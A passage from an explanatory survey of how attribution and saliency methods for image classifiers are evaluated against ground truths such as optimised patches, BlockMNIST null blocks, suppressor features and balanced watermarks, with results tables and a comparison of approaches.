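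Deeper layers are nonlinear, so they have no null space in the strict sense. Liu and colleagues instead optimised noise added to the embeddings, using a loss that keeps the logits steady and rewards larger noise. The noise they learned from about 9,500 pictures had little effect on predictions for about 4,000 others, but shuffling its elements made it much more harmful. This noise is similar to an optimised patch that works on many pictures, and its effect on the output is likewise only approximately zero.

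### Objects that appear in every class

For most of their benchmark, Yang and Kim trained networks on pictures in which an object is useless for the task. They pasted objects of ten kinds into scenes of ten kinds, with 1,000 pictures for each of the 100 combinations. They then trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene. Each kind of object appears equally often in each kind of scene, so the objects don't help the second network name the scene.

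Removing the objects left the scene network's accuracy about the same, at 95.5% compared with 94.0%, while the object network's fell to 9.7%, roughly chance. The objects therefore matter much less to the scene network than to the object network, but they are not null. For most of the pictures that the scene network classified correctly, its confidence rose when the object was removed, perhaps because the object had been hiding part of the scene.

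Yang and Kim therefore use scores that require only a comparison. The model contrast score is the object's average attribution in the object network minus its average attribution in the scene network. For example, averages of 0.40 and 0.15 give a score of 0.25, while blank maps give a score of 0. GradCAM did best among the saliency methods. TCAV, which measures a network's sensitivity to a concept such as "dog" without scoring pixels, did slightly better than GradCAM.

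The input dependence rate, which uses only the scene network, is the percentage of pictures in which a region receives less attribution when it contains the object than when it contains the original scenery. The rate is about 50% for random regions. GradCAM and Gradient had the highest rates.

Another experiment varied how many scene classes contained a dog. When the dog appeared in between one and six of the ten classes, always including bamboo forests, removing it lowered the accuracy on bamboo forests by 14 to 21 percentage points. When it appeared in seven or more, removing it changed the accuracy by at most 2 points. A dog that appears in seven classes is still informative, because it rules out the other three, but the network hardly used it to classify bamboo forests. We therefore cannot infer a feature's importance from the training data.

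*AttributionLab* gives an example of the same problem. Zhang and colleagues trained a network on pictures with informative objects both in the centre and at the edge. The network reached 100% accuracy on the training pictures while using only the objects at the edge. Scoring saliency maps by where the informative objects were would have penalised a correct map for leaving out the centre. Many different networks can fit the same data equally well, so accuracy alone does not show which one training has produced.

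### A digit and a null block

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, trained networks on a simpler dataset called BlockMNIST. Each picture consists of two blocks of 28 by 28 pixels, one above the other, in random order. One is the signal block, which contains a handwritten 0 or 1 that determines the class. The other is the null block, which contains the same square pattern in every picture.

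The networks classified 99.99% of the test pictures correctly, and setting every pixel of the null block to zero changed almost none of their predictions. The gradients of ordinarily trained networks still marked both blocks, while those of networks trained to resist small adversarial changes marked only the digit.

Shah and colleagues attribute the difference to "feature leakage". The digit is at the top in half of the training pictures and at the bottom in the other half, with the null block in the other position, so the network has to respond to digits in both places. The gradient in the null block then shows how the output would change if parts of a digit began to appear there. When Shah and colleagues always put the digit at the top, ordinary gradients highlighted the digit and mostly not the null block. But these networks were right only about 55% of the time when the digit was at the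 bottom.

Shah and colleagues also prove a version of this for networks with one very wide hidden layer. Suppose a picture consists of ten numbers. One of the first five, chosen at random, is +1 or −1 and gives the label, while the other nine numbers are zero. One of the classifiers that leave the widest margin for error on such data has gradients of equal size at the first five positions and zero at the last five. Only a fifth of its total gradient falls on the number that determines a given picture's label. The last five positions get zero because they are uninformative in every picture.

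The leaked gradient correctly describes the effect of small changes, and Shah and colleagues agree that the behaviour looks natural in hindsight. They worry that a person would take the marked block to be a reason for the prediction. The removal test is also looser than the test for an optimised patch, because a logit could fall from 9 to 6 without changing the prediction if the other class stayed at 2.

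### Suppressors

An uninformative region can even be essential to a good network. A suppressor is a feature that carries no information about the label by itself but helps to remove noise from one that does. Let y be the label and s some unrelated interference, and suppose the network receives

x₁ = y + s and x₂ = s.

The best prediction is x₁ − x₂, which equals y exactly. If y = 1 and s = 2, then x₁ = 3, x₂ = 2 and the output is 1. Gradient gives x₂ a score of −1, while Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value both give it −2 with zero as the reference. All three scores are correct, even though x₂ is independent of the label. In the statistical terms used earlier, x₂ is a marginal null but not a conditional null, because it determines the label once x₁ is known.

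A translucent watermark can play the same role. Where it covers an animal, each pixel mixes the brightness of the fur with that of the watermark. A network that detects the watermark on the plain background can correct for it on the fur. Putting the watermark on equal numbers of cats and dogs makes it uninformative, but does not make the network ignore it.

### Watermarks with three roles in training

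In *Feature salience*, Benedict Clark and colleagues tested whether attribution reflects what a network has learned about a watermark. They trained convolutional networks on three versions of a set of 9,600 photographs of cats and dogs. In the confounded version, the watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, so it helped to predict the class. In the balanced version, it appeared on half the dogs and half the cats. The third version had no watermarks. They trained 25 networks on each version, one for each combination of five random data splits and five random starting points.

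The researchers measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a network ranks a random picture of one class above a random picture of the other. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 50%.

| Trained on | Tested on confounded pictures | Tested on balanced pictures | Tested without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded pictures | 92.3% | 79.0% | 86.3% |
| Balanced pictures | 88.7% | 88.6% | 89.2% |
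| No watermarks | 84.7% | 87.1% | 89.8% |

The confounded networks relied on the watermark, because their performance dropped by more than 13 points when the watermark no longer predicted the class. The balanced networks performed almost equally well on all three tests. A method that explains what a network has learned should give different explanations for the two groups.

The researchers then explained every test picture twice, with and without the watermark, using five methods. They divided the average absolute attribution per pixel in the watermarked area by the average over the whole picture. In all three groups of networks, this ratio was around 1 without the watermark and around 2 with it. The watermark covers about 12% of the pixels, so a ratio of 2 means it received about 24% of the absolute attribution.

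The next table gives the percentage of the variation in this ratio that each factor explains (R² multiplied by 100).

| Factor | Deconvolution | Integrated Gradients | Gradient SHAP | LRP-ε | LRP-αβ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark present in the test picture | 45 | 64 | 63 | 67 | 54 |
| Training version, all three | 31 | 11 | 10 | 8 | 15 |
| Training version, confounded or balanced only | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

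Attribution to the watermark was almost the same whether or not it had predicted the class in training. Networks trained without watermarks gave it the highest ratios, so unfamiliarity seems to increase attribution. The expected effect of suppression did not appear, since the balanced networks gave the watermark less attribution than the networks trained without it.

Clark and colleagues conclude that the attributions depend mainly on visual salience. A simple edge filter, which uses no network, also gave the watermarked area a higher ratio when the watermark was present. A second study, on 30,000 pictures of animals and vehicles, supported this conclusion. Brightening a whole picture raised the share of attribution on its lightness values for every method except Deconvolution, regardless of what the networks had learned about brightness.

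To separate the effect of edges from that of brightness, the researchers reversed the encoding so that high numbers stood for dark pixels. The pictures looked the same and the networks performed about as well. But the watermark now lowered the ratio for Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε, and for Integrated Gradients in two of the three groups. Deconvolution and LRP-αβ still gave the watermark extra attribution.

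For methods that use a reference, this reversal may not be a mistake. The reference was an image of zeros, which is black in the original encoding and white in the reversed one. The watermark brightened pixels, so it moved them away from the reference in the original encoding and towards it in the reversed one.

The main result needs a similar qualification because the watermark is not a known null. The drop from 89.8% to 87.1% in the last row of the performance table suggests that the watermark affected even the networks trained without it, so a high ratio may be partly correct. Absolute values also hide whether the watermark counted towards "dog" or "cat", which is where the confounded networks should have differed most. All the networks had already processed each picture in both forms, so comparing their logits would show how much each one used the watermark. Despite these reservations,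 the study is strong evidence that a highlighted watermark does not reveal a shortcut, because the maps looked much the same whether or not the network had learned one.

### Choosing a ground truth

For a classifier already in use, the realistic options are an optimised patch and, in some vision transformers, the null space of the first layer, because neither requires changing the weights. The other methods are more useful for finding out why an explanation failed. If Integrated Gradients marks an optimised patch but not a disconnected cell, the cause is more likely to be effects that cancel out inside the patch than a software bug. If it marks the disconnected cell too, the software almost certainly has a bug.

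| Ground truth | What is guaranteed | Realism | Main cost | Suitable use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised patch | The chosen output stays nearly the same in the coalitions tested; single pixels may still matter | Unaltered network, artificial patch | A separate optimisation and several checks | Testing how methods treat the presence of a whole region |
| Cut connections (DiFull) | No pixel in the region can affect the output | Real photographs and trained filters, altered final layers | Rebuilding the end of the network | Finding methods that mark the right features in the wrong place, and checking software |
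| Hand-set weights (*AttributionLab*) | The relevance and sign of every pixel | Coloured shapes and an artificial network | Designing a network for each task | Finding out how signs, segments and references affect a method |
| First-layer null space | An added pattern changes no output, apart from rounding and clipping | Unaltered vision transformer, restricted patterns | One matrix calculation, but many models have little or no null space | Testing whether a map reacts to a visible change with no effect |
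| Objects common to all classes | The object matters less than in a comparison network | Photographs with pasted objects | Training at least two networks | Comparing attribution between networks |
| Null block (BlockMNIST) | The block carries no label information, and removing it rarely changes the prediction | Simple digits | Training a small network | Studying why gradients mark empty positions |
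| Balanced watermark | The watermark carries no label information, but the network may use it | Photographs with a common artefact | Training many networks | Testing whether maps reveal a learned shortcut |
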